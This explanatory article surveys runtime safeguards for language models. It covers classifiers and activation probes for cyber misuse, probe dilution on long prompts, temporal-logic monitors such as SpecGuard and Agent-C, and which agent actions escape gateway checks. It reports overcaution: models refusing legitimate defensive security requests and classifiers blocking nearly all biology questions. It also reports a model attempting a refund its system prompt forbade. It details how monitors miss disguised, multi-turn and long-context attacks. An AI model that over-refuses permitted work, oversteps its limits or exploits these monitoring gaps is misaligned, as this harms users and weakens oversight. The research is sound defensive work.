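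Flagged requests to Fable no longer have to be refused. The software can pass them to a less capable model instead, which makes false alarms less disruptive for the user. In its June 2026 system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers detected cyber tasks so reliably that Fable 5 performed about as well on them as the older Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the classifiers catch undisguised requests, but weaker evidence that they catch jailbreaks, because standard tests aren't written to disguise their purpose.

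Because false alarms are less disruptive, Anthropic could also add what it calls a safety margin, in which the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless so as to miss fewer dangerous ones. When Fable 5 launched, the margin for biology was so wide that the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggers the switch to the weaker model. The 0.05% refusal rate from January therefore can't be assumed to apply to these models, whose classifiers cover more subjects and have wider margins.

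Evidence about attacks on the 2026 models is thinner. In the summer, the US government imposed export controls after someone reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the replacement classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure is for a fixed attack that the developers already knew, so it is weak evidence about adaptive attackers.

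Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic is developing with its partners. A jailbreak's level depends on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. Anthropic's statement does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

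A classifier's protection depends on whether it is running as well as on its recall. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company downgraded its February assessment as a result.

In October, Anthropic reported on an automated system that searches for weaknesses in its biological-weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entries from bounty programmes between April and September in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people took weeks or months. Anthropic has not yet published the details, and beating the best human entry does not necessarily mean getting a full answer. But the January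 comparison counted the vulnerabilities that human attackers found per thousand queries, so it may understate what an attacker with a comparable automated system could find.

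## Monitoring long agent sessions for cyber misuse

A classifier can judge a question about nerve agents together with its answer, because both fit on a page. But an LLM agent that breaks into a network may run hundreds of commands, most of which an administrator might also run. In November 2026 Reflection AI, a company that develops open-weight models, published the Iris Cyber Probe, an activation probe built for such sessions. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test sessions, while a large language model reading the same text caught 72.7%.

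### What changes in a long session

An intruder's agent does harm in only part of a session. It also installs software, fixes its own scripts and reads manuals. In Reflection's test sessions, about a fifth of the passages were harmful. A monitor that gives one verdict on the whole session cannot identify which step the surrounding software should stop, and a monitor that sees only one step lacks the context to classify it.

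Harmful and harmless security work also look alike, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, so models sometimes refuse legitimate requests from defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams had made while defending live systems in a national competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 30.5% of those that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload".

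Telling the models that the work was authorised made them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement and 11.6% of the others. Some of that gap could come from differences in the tasks, but removing the statement from the same requests lowered refusals to 13.7%. The models are old, and the count includes vague answers as well as outright refusals, so current rates may be lower.

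A second LLM could judge each step in context as the session unfolds, but this is slow and takes a lot of computation. In a session with 20 steps of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that judges every step together with everything before it has to process 210,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the session. Software can reuse much of that work between checks, but Kimi K3, the strongest text monitor in Reflection's main comparison, still needs roughly 208 billion operations for each new token, compared with about 688,000 for the Iris probe. The agent may also have to wait for each verdict before it can act.

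Length also makes text monitors less accurate. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, and Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that frontier models miss dangerous actions more often as transcripts get longer. In a synthetic test, *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and that nothing in the monitors' short-session results predicted which two would fail.

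### How the Iris probe scores a token

The probe watches Beam, a Reflection model with 501 billion parameters. The probe itself has about 350,000. For each token, it takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one of Beam's middle layers, aₜ, and compresses them into 64 features:

fₜ = GELU(W · norm(aₜ) + b)

Here norm rescales the numbers, W and b are learned weights, and GELU is a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. GELU lets the probe respond to combinations of signals that a linear probe would miss.

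The features then update a memory of 128 numbers, mₜ, which starts at zero in every conversation:

mₜ = (1 − kₜ) · mₜ₋₁ + kₜ · cₜ

The probe computes both the new content cₜ and the gate kₜ from the current features. Each memory number has its own gate, between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 keeps the old value and a gate near 1 replaces it. The last step is the same as in Anthropic's probe, with the memory in place of the activations:

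pₜ = σ(w · mₜ + b′)

For example, one number in the probe's memory might be 2.0 after a user asks the agent to destroy a company's records. After 200 tokens of routine text with new content of 0, the number would still be 1.64 with a gate of 0.001, but practically zero with a gate of 0.05. The probe learns during training which signals to keep. Anthropic's January probe, by comparison, averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training.

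A probe without memory still draws on earlier text, because Beam's activations at each token already reflect it. In Reflection's comparison, such a probe caught 83.3% of harmful passages. The memory accounts for much of the remaining gain, and it adds the same small amount of work per token however long the session gets.

### Labelling passages instead of conversations

A probe that scores every token needs training labels that show where the harm is. Anthropic trained its probe with one label per exchange. Alfano and colleagues divided each session into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk. Within a chunk, they used nearly the same weighted loss as Anthropic. A chunk can contain both a harmful command and the reasoning that leads to it, so an alarm during the reasoning, before the command runs, counts as correct.

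They tested whether chunk labels help by training otherwise identical probes on either chunk labels or one label per session. They compared the probes using partial AUROC, which summarises how well a detector separates harmful from harmless cases at false positive rates below 10%. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful actions and answers by the model | Finding sessions that contain harm |
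|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Session labels work slightly better than chunk labels for identifying suspicious sessions, but far worse for finding the harmful part. An operator who only wants a list of accounts to review could therefore do without chunk labels. Chunk labels matter if the software is meant to intervene during the session, because the alarm should stop once the model has refused and returned to harmless work.

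Many of the training sessions came from automated red teaming, in which one AI agent tries to get another to misbehave. The red-teaming agent is given an objective and a description of a computer system. It plays the user, watches what the target does, and can follow up, change a tool's result or return to an earlier point. The tools either run in an isolated container or are simulated in text by another model. In a separate trial on 100 harmful objectives, the agent got Beam to comply with 84% of them within 256 queries each, so Beam's refusals are a weak safeguard against a persistent attacker.

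Such synthetic sessions make up only a third of the 52,387 used for training. More than half came from real deployments and the rest from two vendors. A probe trained on synthetic sessions alone scored 0.698 on deployment and vendor sessions, while one trained on a mixture of about the same size scored 0.836.

An LLM judge produced all the labels. It first chose the boundaries between chunks, then answered a fixed series of questions about Reflection's cyber policy for each chunk. Where it was unsure, it asked more specific questions or followed both possible answers, and it gave a label only if every route led to the same verdict. This used far more computation per chunk than would be practical for a live monitor. The judge left fewer than one in a thousand test chunks unlabelled, so Reflection did not improve its results by discarding many difficult cases. The judge therefore also reached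 a firm verdict on almost every borderline chunk, which is surprising in a field where experts disagree.

### What the 93.1% measures

Reflection set each monitor's thresholds on one collection of sessions so that the monitor would flag at most 5% of the harmless ones, then tested the monitor on another collection. It repeated the test with a 1% limit.

| | Iris, 5% limit | Kimi K3, 5% limit | Iris, 1% limit | Kimi K3, 1% limit |
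|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5% limit, the two monitors are almost equally good at recognising sessions that contain harm. The probe is 20 points better at finding the individual harmful chunks, but it also raises more false alarms on harmless ones. It scores higher on the partial AUROC too (0.884 against 0.781), so its lead does not depend on the extra false alarms. At the 1% limit, the probe is clearly ahead at both tasks, but it misses about a third of the harmful chunks.

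The probe may also catch a harmful chunk too late. Of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, it raised its first alarm before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. It raised no alarm in the other 168. The first harmful step therefore went through without an alarm in about a third of these sessions. Missing that step is acceptable if it was a scan but serious if it deleted a database.

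The probe had an advantage in the comparison with Kimi K3 because Reflection trained it on more than a million chunks labelled under Reflection's own policy. Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that got the policy in a prompt and one attempt at each chunk. A text monitor trained on the same labels might close much of the gap. On standalone harmful requests, the three text monitors Reflection tested were better than the probe at low false positive rates. The Kimi K3 comparison supports using the probe for continuous monitoring, where a trained text monitor would still be expensive, but it doesn't show that activations contain more information than text.

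Because the same LLM workflow labelled the training and test sessions, the 93.1% measures agreement with that judge. If the judge consistently misses some kind of attack, the probe learns to miss it too, and the test counts the mistake as correct. There is some evidence that the judge missed harmful chunks. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% in harmless sessions, and when the researchers read some of the flagged chunks, many appeared harmful after all. This suggests that the true false positive rate is lower than reported. But the researchers read only flagged chunks, so they could not have found harmful ones that both the probe and the judge missed. Human experts would have to label a random sample to find those.

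### Attacks that could not adapt

A second test used outside judgements of harm, from the security company Gray Swan. Its attack agent, Shade, had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 forbidden behaviours. Gray Swan judged that 1,282 of them (8.27%) succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed these through the probe, which flagged 1,171 before Beam's answer began and another 24 during the answer. It missed the remaining 87, or 0.56% of all attempts.

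The 0.56% figure counts every flagged attack as blocked, including those flagged partway through an answer. If those don't count as blocked, the figure rises only slightly, to 0.72%. A larger concern is that when Gray Swan ran Shade, it adapted its attacks to Beam without the probe, so they test the probe only against a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan also supplied some of the training sessions, so the probe may have seen similar attacks during training.

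Even the fixed list left gaps that a patient attacker could exploit. For 16 of the 88 behaviours, at least one successful attack went unflagged. An attacker seeking one of those 16 needs only one such attack, however rare it is among all attempts. Before monitoring, 77 behaviours had a successful attack, so the probe still flagged every successful attack for most of them.

The probe also cannot combine evidence from several sessions, because its memory starts at zero in each conversation. Better training would not remove this limit. The probe might still recognise single steps of a divided campaign such as GTG-1002's.

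### The cost of a live probe

Reflection built the probe into SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, and measured its effect in SGLang. Beam ran on four graphics processors (GPUs) and served 64 simultaneous users, who received each token only after the probe had scored it.

| | No probe | Probe on a fifth GPU | Probe sharing one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of output | – | 0.6% | 4.8% |
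| Median time for a full response | 3.16 s | 3.50 s | 3.72 s |

The 0.6% in the paper's summary does not account for the fifth GPU. Output per GPU falls by about 20%, so sharing is cheaper unless one extra GPU can serve several copies of the model, which Reflection did not test. Either way, the delay is about half a second or less, which is practical for an agent that works for minutes or hours.

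The probe works only if the model's operator chooses to run it. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October. An attacker can download them and run Beam without the probe. A hosting company can use the probe to protect its service, but only for Beam, because the probe was trained on that model's activations.

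### Why Google's first probes failed on long prompts

Companies with closed models control every copy of them, and some already use probes to detect cyber misuse. Anthropic has extended its probes to cover high-risk behaviour it found in real misuse. Google uses probes in Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The probes in the paper examine only what users send to the model, which can include a long conversation or an entire codebase. The researchers trained most of these probes on short prompts and tested them on harmful requests surrounded by up to about a million tokens of ordinary code.

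The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages them. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +8 each and all others score −0.5. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is +0.35, which counts as harmful. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.499, almost the same as the −0.5 for a prompt with no harmful tokens. This probe missed 99% of the long attacks.

An attention probe missed 88%, even though it learns to give suspicious tokens more weight. The weights are relative, so the ordinary tokens in a long prompt can together outweigh the harmful ones. If each harmful token counts 400 times as much as an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens carry 98% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 4% in the long one.

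One remedy is to use the highest score of any token in the prompt, which surrounding text cannot dilute. However, each additional token is another chance for a false alarm, and one probe of this kind flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Google's researchers chose a compromise that calculates a weighted average of the scores within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and still prevents the rest of the prompt from diluting the score of a harmful passage.

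| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks spread over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
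| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The window design achieved nearly the same result with short training prompts, which is useful to a company that has to retrain its probes often.

The improvement did not carry over to the other tests. The selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks that turned malicious over several turns. The training data contained only 41 such conversations, so more examples might help. The probe also missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten to disguise them. The researchers call this adaptive red teaming, but the final test used only one rewrite per request. They had found that letting the attacker learn from its failures worked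 no better than repeating the first attempt, though a more capable attacker might do better. The selected probe has an overall error of 2.64% despite these misses because the score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many attacks of both kinds as the selected probe. Passing only the probe's uncertain cases to Flash, in a cascade like Anthropic's, produced fewer errors overall than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But a disguised attack that the probe confidently scores low never reaches Flash.

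Google's results suggest that Reflection was right to use long training sessions. However, only 29 of Reflection's synthetic test sessions contained chunks preceded by more than 128,000 tokens. In those tests, every monitor became less accurate as length increased, though the Iris probe remained the most accurate. It is unknown how much harm the probe would catch in a session of half a million tokens, because Reflection's harmful sessions end at about 221,000.

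### Thresholds that shift in use

Reflection's 5% is the share of harmless sessions that the probe flagged at least once, in a collection chosen to be difficult and full of security work. Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of ordinary exchanges that its classifiers refused, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the probe is a hundred times as disruptive.

Reflection also ran the probe on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. It flagged 18 of them (0.56%) with the threshold unchanged and three with the stricter threshold. These rates are per session, so if a session contained 20 exchanges, 0.56% would correspond to about 0.03% per exchange. At the 0.56% rate, the probe would flag about 5,600 of every million ordinary sessions, and most alarms would be false if attacks are as rare as in the earlier calculation for Anthropic's classifiers.

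A threshold gives its nominal false positive rate only on traffic that resembles the data used to set it. The rate fell to about a tenth of its nominal value when the sessions became easier, but it can also rise. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions, 6.9% of those from real deployments and 9.6% of those from one vendor.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied this shift in four detectors that use a model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. One recent detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the model. Because the threshold was based on only 200 prompts, chance could push the false-positive rate up to about 9%, so most of the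 excess is real. Real users' prompts scored higher than Dolly's, partly because MTK had used other Dolly prompts as its examples of harmless text.

The results for a linear probe, the simplest of the four, show what happens when the operator corrects the threshold using real users' prompts. Detection rates are averages over twelve families of published jailbreaks.

| Model | Real users' harmless prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, corrected 5% threshold | Attacks caught, corrected 1% threshold |
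|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

Much of the detectors' apparent protection came from flagging too many harmless prompts. With the false positive rate held to about 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model. The usual summary measure, the full AUROC, does not show this. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, and MTK reached 0.962 on Llama-3. At the 1% threshold, MTK caught only 17.4% of attacks there, because most attacks scored higher than typical harmless prompts but lower than the top 1% of harmless prompts.

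Small changes in a threshold can also have large effects. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK's detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. On Llama-3, adding examples of that family to MTK's reference data raised the family's detection rate from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change cut detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

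These percentages should not be applied to Reflection's or Google's probes, because Tehabsim and colleagues tested single prompts on four older models with seven or eight billion parameters and trained their linear probe on only 1,600 examples. However, their attackers did not try to evade the detectors, so an unusually hard test does not explain the low detection rates.

An operator can limit the shift by setting thresholds on its own recent traffic and checking them regularly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes automating part of this with a statistical test that tracks a classifier's scores and triggers an alert when traffic no longer resembles the calibration data. Real traffic includes some attacks, which raise the threshold if the operator mistakes them for harmless use. The error is small as long as attacks are much rarer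 than the permitted false positives. With a 1% false-positive limit and one attack per thousand sessions, attacks could account for at most a tenth of the flagged sessions the limit allows.

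## Checking conversations and tool calls against written rules

Some runtime monitors check a conversation, or an agent's tool calls, against written rules. Software turns the conversation or calls into a list of facts and raises an alarm if the facts match a forbidden pattern. The operator can see which pattern matched, whereas a probe gives only a score, such as 0.93. The same facts always produce the same verdict, and anyone with the record can repeat the check. Engineers have long used this method, called runtime verification, for robots and self-driving cars. With language models, extracting the facts is the weak point, because it is much harder to do reliably from free text than from a tool call.

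### Turning a message into true-or-false statements

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for jailbreaks that a user spreads over several turns. A guard that judges each turn separately can miss these jailbreaks, because the user may state a forbidden aim in one message and write only "continue" in the next.

SpecGuard describes each turn (one user message and its reply) with 15 true-or-false statements, called propositions. Six concern the user's message, such as whether the user pursues a harmful aim. Seven concern the reply, such as whether it gives step-by-step detail or effectively refuses. The other two summarise earlier turns.

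SpecGuard decides which propositions are true without using a language model. It uses 52 matchers, fixed programs that each look for one type of evidence in Chinese or English text, such as a numbered list, a quantity with a unit or a phrase of refusal. They search up to three neighbouring passages at a time and record what they found, where, and who wrote it. Six more matchers connect pieces of evidence, for example by linking "continue" to the aim the user stated earlier. SpecGuard then marks a proposition true if the evidence meets fixed conditions. For example, it registers one kind of detailed help only if words about the harmful topic, instructions and specifics occur close together and the reply contains no effective refusal.

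Li and colleagues left out propositions such as "this is an attack" so that the final judgement would come from the rules and not the matchers. But the proposition "the user pursues a concrete harmful aim" already contains much of that judgement.

### Carrying information from turn to turn

SpecGuard has ten rules, four about a single turn and six about two consecutive turns. Every rule requires evidence that the reply helped, so a harmful request that the model refuses outright does not raise an alarm. The rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Only two are needed here, F ("at some turn") and X ("at the next turn").

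Imagine a tutoring service that may explain mathematics but must not hand out solutions to graded exercises. It could use four propositions:

- S: the pupil wants the solution to a graded exercise.
- C: the pupil asks the tutor to carry on.
- D: the reply contains worked steps.
- R: the reply refuses.

The forbidden pattern is then

F( S ∧ X( C ∧ D ∧ ¬R ) )

In words, the pupil wants a solution at some turn and asks the tutor to continue at the next, and the tutor then gives worked steps without refusing. SpecGuard's rule for continued harmful requests has nearly the same form.

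Software converts the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as each turn arrives. This one has three states. It starts in "searching", moves to "waiting" when S is true, and then to "violation" if the next turn completes the pattern.

Suppose the pupil asks for the solution to exercise 4, and the tutor declines. The pupil repeats the request but asks the tutor to begin by explaining the question, which the tutor does. The pupil then writes "go on", and the model drafts a full solution.

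| Turn | True propositions | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, R | Searching | Waiting |
| 2 | S | Waiting | Waiting |
| 3 (draft) | C, D | Waiting | Violation |

Nothing in the third turn is suspicious by itself, since "go on" is harmless and tutors normally provide worked steps. The automaton catches it because its state stores one fact from the previous turn. If the pupil had talked only about the weather in turn 2, the automaton would have returned to "searching" and this rule would have missed turn 3. SpecGuard covers longer gaps with its two propositions about earlier turns, so the matchers have to keep track of those turns.

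SpecGuard holds the draft in a private buffer before it reaches the pupil and runs it through a copy of the automata. If no automaton reaches "violation", SpecGuard releases the reply and saves the new states. Otherwise it withholds the draft and blocks it, replaces it or sends it to a person for review, depending on the operator's policy. The withheld draft never enters the saved record, so the automaton is still in "waiting" when the model drafts another reply.

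Each alarm comes with the rule, the turns involved and the passages used to judge each proposition true, so the operator can tell whether a disputed alarm came from a bad rule or a misread sentence.

### What the tests and the proof cover

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 recorded conversations from three collections. In the two parts of SafeDialBench, a conversation counts as positive if a reply breaks safety rules. In SafeMTData, a whole automated attack counts as positive, even if the model refuses at the end. For each collection, the table compares SpecGuard with the best of four open guard models. The column for single-turn rules is calculated from the paper's counts.

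| Collection | Conversations | SpecGuard: recall | SpecGuard: false positives | Single-turn rules only: recall | Best guard model: recall | Best guard model: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 97.1% | 62.7% | 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 88.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |
| SafeMTData, English | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 79.8% | 58.3% | 6.5% |

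The guard models judged each turn without the earlier ones, which put them at a disadvantage on attacks that span several turns. SafeDream, a learned detector that follows the whole conversation, reached 91.8% recall with 6.6% false positives on SafeDialBench, according to its own paper. SpecGuard averaged 97.6% recall with 6.7% false positives on the same benchmark, a much smaller lead than it had over the guard models, and the two tests followed different protocols.

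The rules that span two turns add between one and eleven percentage points of recall and very few false alarms, but most of SpecGuard's lead over the guard models comes from the matchers and the single-turn rules. The hand-written text patterns work surprisingly well in two languages. They were developed on other data and fixed before the evaluation, but an independent test on new conversations would still be valuable, particularly on ordinary traffic, where a false positive rate of 10.7% would interrupt about one in nine harmless English conversations.

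The attacks were recorded, so the attackers also could not react to SpecGuard. Li and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker in their threat model but did not test one. They concede that publishing the rules could help people evade them.

The correctness theorem covers the automaton but not the matchers that decide which propositions are true. It states that, for any sequence of propositions, the automaton reaches "violation" exactly when the sequence satisfies the formula. In the tutoring example, it guarantees an alarm whenever S is followed by C and D without R, but not that D is true when the draft contains worked steps. If the matchers overlook the steps, the automaton finds no violation. The paper states this limitation in an appendix but reports no error rates for the individual propositions. Since the automaton applies the formula correctly, every miss and false alarm in the table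 comes from a wrong proposition, an unsuitable rule or a debatable label.

The paper also presents SpecGuard as the first use of runtime verification on conversations themselves. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes a similar system, TemporalGuard, that checks conversations against temporal-logic rules.

SpecGuard's check takes little computation. On an Apple M4 processor, it averaged 13.8 milliseconds per turn with four processes sharing the work, so each turn occupied one process for about 55 milliseconds. Users are more likely to notice the buffering, because SpecGuard has to wait for the complete draft, whereas Anthropic's classifiers score an answer as it appears.

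### Rules about the order of tool calls

Tool calls are easier to check than conversations, because a call already consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of calls. In one of their examples, a shop's agent must establish who the customer is before it opens an order. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

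```
before( open_order(order),
        c = find_user(email),
        output(c) = owner(order) )
```

Agent-C translates this into first-order logic:

∀t [ callₜ = open_order(o) → ∃t′ < t ( callₜ′ = find_user ∧ outputₜ′ = owner(o) ) ]

Before the agent opens any order, it must have run a customer lookup that returned the owner of that order. A lookup that returned someone else does not count.

In one test, a customer called Sofia Li wanted to return a camera and gave an order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against a policy in plain English, opened the order immediately and disclosed its details. Agent-C handles the same call in three steps:

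1. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, without executing it.
2. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, checks whether any continuation of this record could satisfy every rule. None can, since no later call can supply an earlier lookup.
3. Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another, until it produces a permitted one. Here that is the customer lookup, after which the agent may open the order.

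The solver checks possible continuations because some rules concern the future. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the agent may open a file as long as it can still close it.

To replace a rejected tool call from an open-weight model, Agent-C can delete the rejected tokens back to the tool's name and penalise the same choice on the next attempt. If the model is available only through a company's API, Agent-C has to resubmit the whole prompt. When it runs out of attempts, it adds an error message to the context so that the model can try something else at the next step.

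The tests of Agent-C used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Compliance with the policy was 100% in every test with Agent-C.

| Model | Tasks | Complied, unguarded | Completed within policy, unguarded | Completed within policy, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
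| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The 100% compliance follows from the paper's theorem that if the record complied with the rules before Agent-C returned a call, it still complies afterwards. The test therefore confirms that the software works, but not that the rules are complete. Task completion is more informative, since a guard could achieve perfect compliance by blocking everything. It rose in all six cases, partly because the measure gives no credit for finishing a task by breaking the policy. The gain is large for the weak model and small for the two stronger ones, which are now old.

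Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the customer asks for something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29.4% of the retail tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. In one task, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for a credit card purchase. The model attempted the refund even though its system prompt prohibited it. Agent-C compared the requested payment method with the one in the shop's database and blocked the refund.

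The price is time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard.

### Actions that never reach the checker

Agent-C's theorem covers only the calls that pass through Agent-C. A shop agent with a fixed set of tools has few other ways to act, but a coding agent that can run scripts has more. The guardscope study mapped 15 paths for an agent's actions and measured how many actions real controls check.

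Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same 15 actions in every run, without a language model, so that differences in the results came from the controls. Each control first had to block a test action, because a control that had failed to start would otherwise have looked like one that let everything past. A separate sensor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened, and guardscope compared this record with the control's own log. Guardscope counted an action as checked if the control had evaluated it, as prevented if something else, such as a firewall, had stopped it, and as bypassed if neither had happened.

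The researchers used two agent programs, Pi and OpenClaw. The controls were two gateways (Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and agentgateway), Pi's own permission checks and policy engine, and ActPlane, which works in the kernel. Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, read credentials or connected directly to the network.

| Control | Tool calls checked | Other actions checked |
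|---|---|---|
| Pi's permission checks plus Microsoft's gateway | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| ActPlane | 0 of 7 | 7 of 8 |

The two controls miss almost entirely different actions, so together they would leave only one unchecked, a network message of a type that ActPlane does not monitor. In another run, a firewall that forced traffic through the gateway prevented both direct network actions, including that message. Nobody tested all three together, but the combination should cover all 15 of these actions.

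Toyoda and colleagues also sorted dozens of existing products by their position in the system, relying mostly on documentation. Gateways were the largest group, although they cover few paths, and ActPlane was the only control they found that enforces rules in the kernel. A company that buys a gateway for its coding agents may therefore have a complete record of the agents' tool calls but no record of what their scripts did. A checked action may still be unsafe, since guardscope does not measure whether the control made the right decision.

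### Who writes the rules

Rules have practical advantages over learned classifiers. A developer can tighten a rule by editing a line, without new training data, and a customer's arguments cannot change the result of a database comparison. A refusal can also name the missing condition, which helps the agent meet it and continue. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a guard written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. When a refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, agents later met the condition and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. With the hints, agents finished 70.9% of their tasks, not significantly less than the 72.7% they finished without the guard.

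Somebody has to write the rules, but companies often already have policies in plain language, which a model can translate into rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules, and an agent using them scored exactly as well as with the hand-written ones. This was a single trial on one well-documented policy, so it shows that the approach is feasible but not how often a model gets a rule wrong. For *LEANGUARD*, a model drafted the 45 rules and people corrected them. The rules cover only those parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce.

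A proof cannot reveal that a rule is missing or too weak. The shop's identity rule, for example, requires a successful lookup by email address, so anyone who knows a customer's address can satisfy it, and Agent-C enforces this weak rule perfectly. For actions that need the customer's consent, the agent has a tool that records approval. The model itself calls that tool, so the rule establishes only that the model reported a "yes", which the customer may not have given. *LEANGUARD* is stricter, because it accepts only a confirmation that comes from outside the model, applies to one specific action and works once.

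Rules also need upkeep. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes 170 rules for tool calls and seven detectors for dangerous sequences of calls. The system gave the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 scenarios, but only with a patched set of rules, and Yang does not present this figure as a result on unseen cases. An operator whose agents keep getting new tools would have to keep patching the rules.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

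General rules can cover harms that the rule writers did not foresee. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) presents five, each requiring approval before a risky type of action such as a payment or a deletion. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, at least one rule matched in 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of the harmless runs, because ordinary tasks involve payments too and the records contain no approvals. In a second collection of 483 attacks, assembled from harmless-looking steps, 136 ended in an action that none of the rules covered, such as a calendar change.

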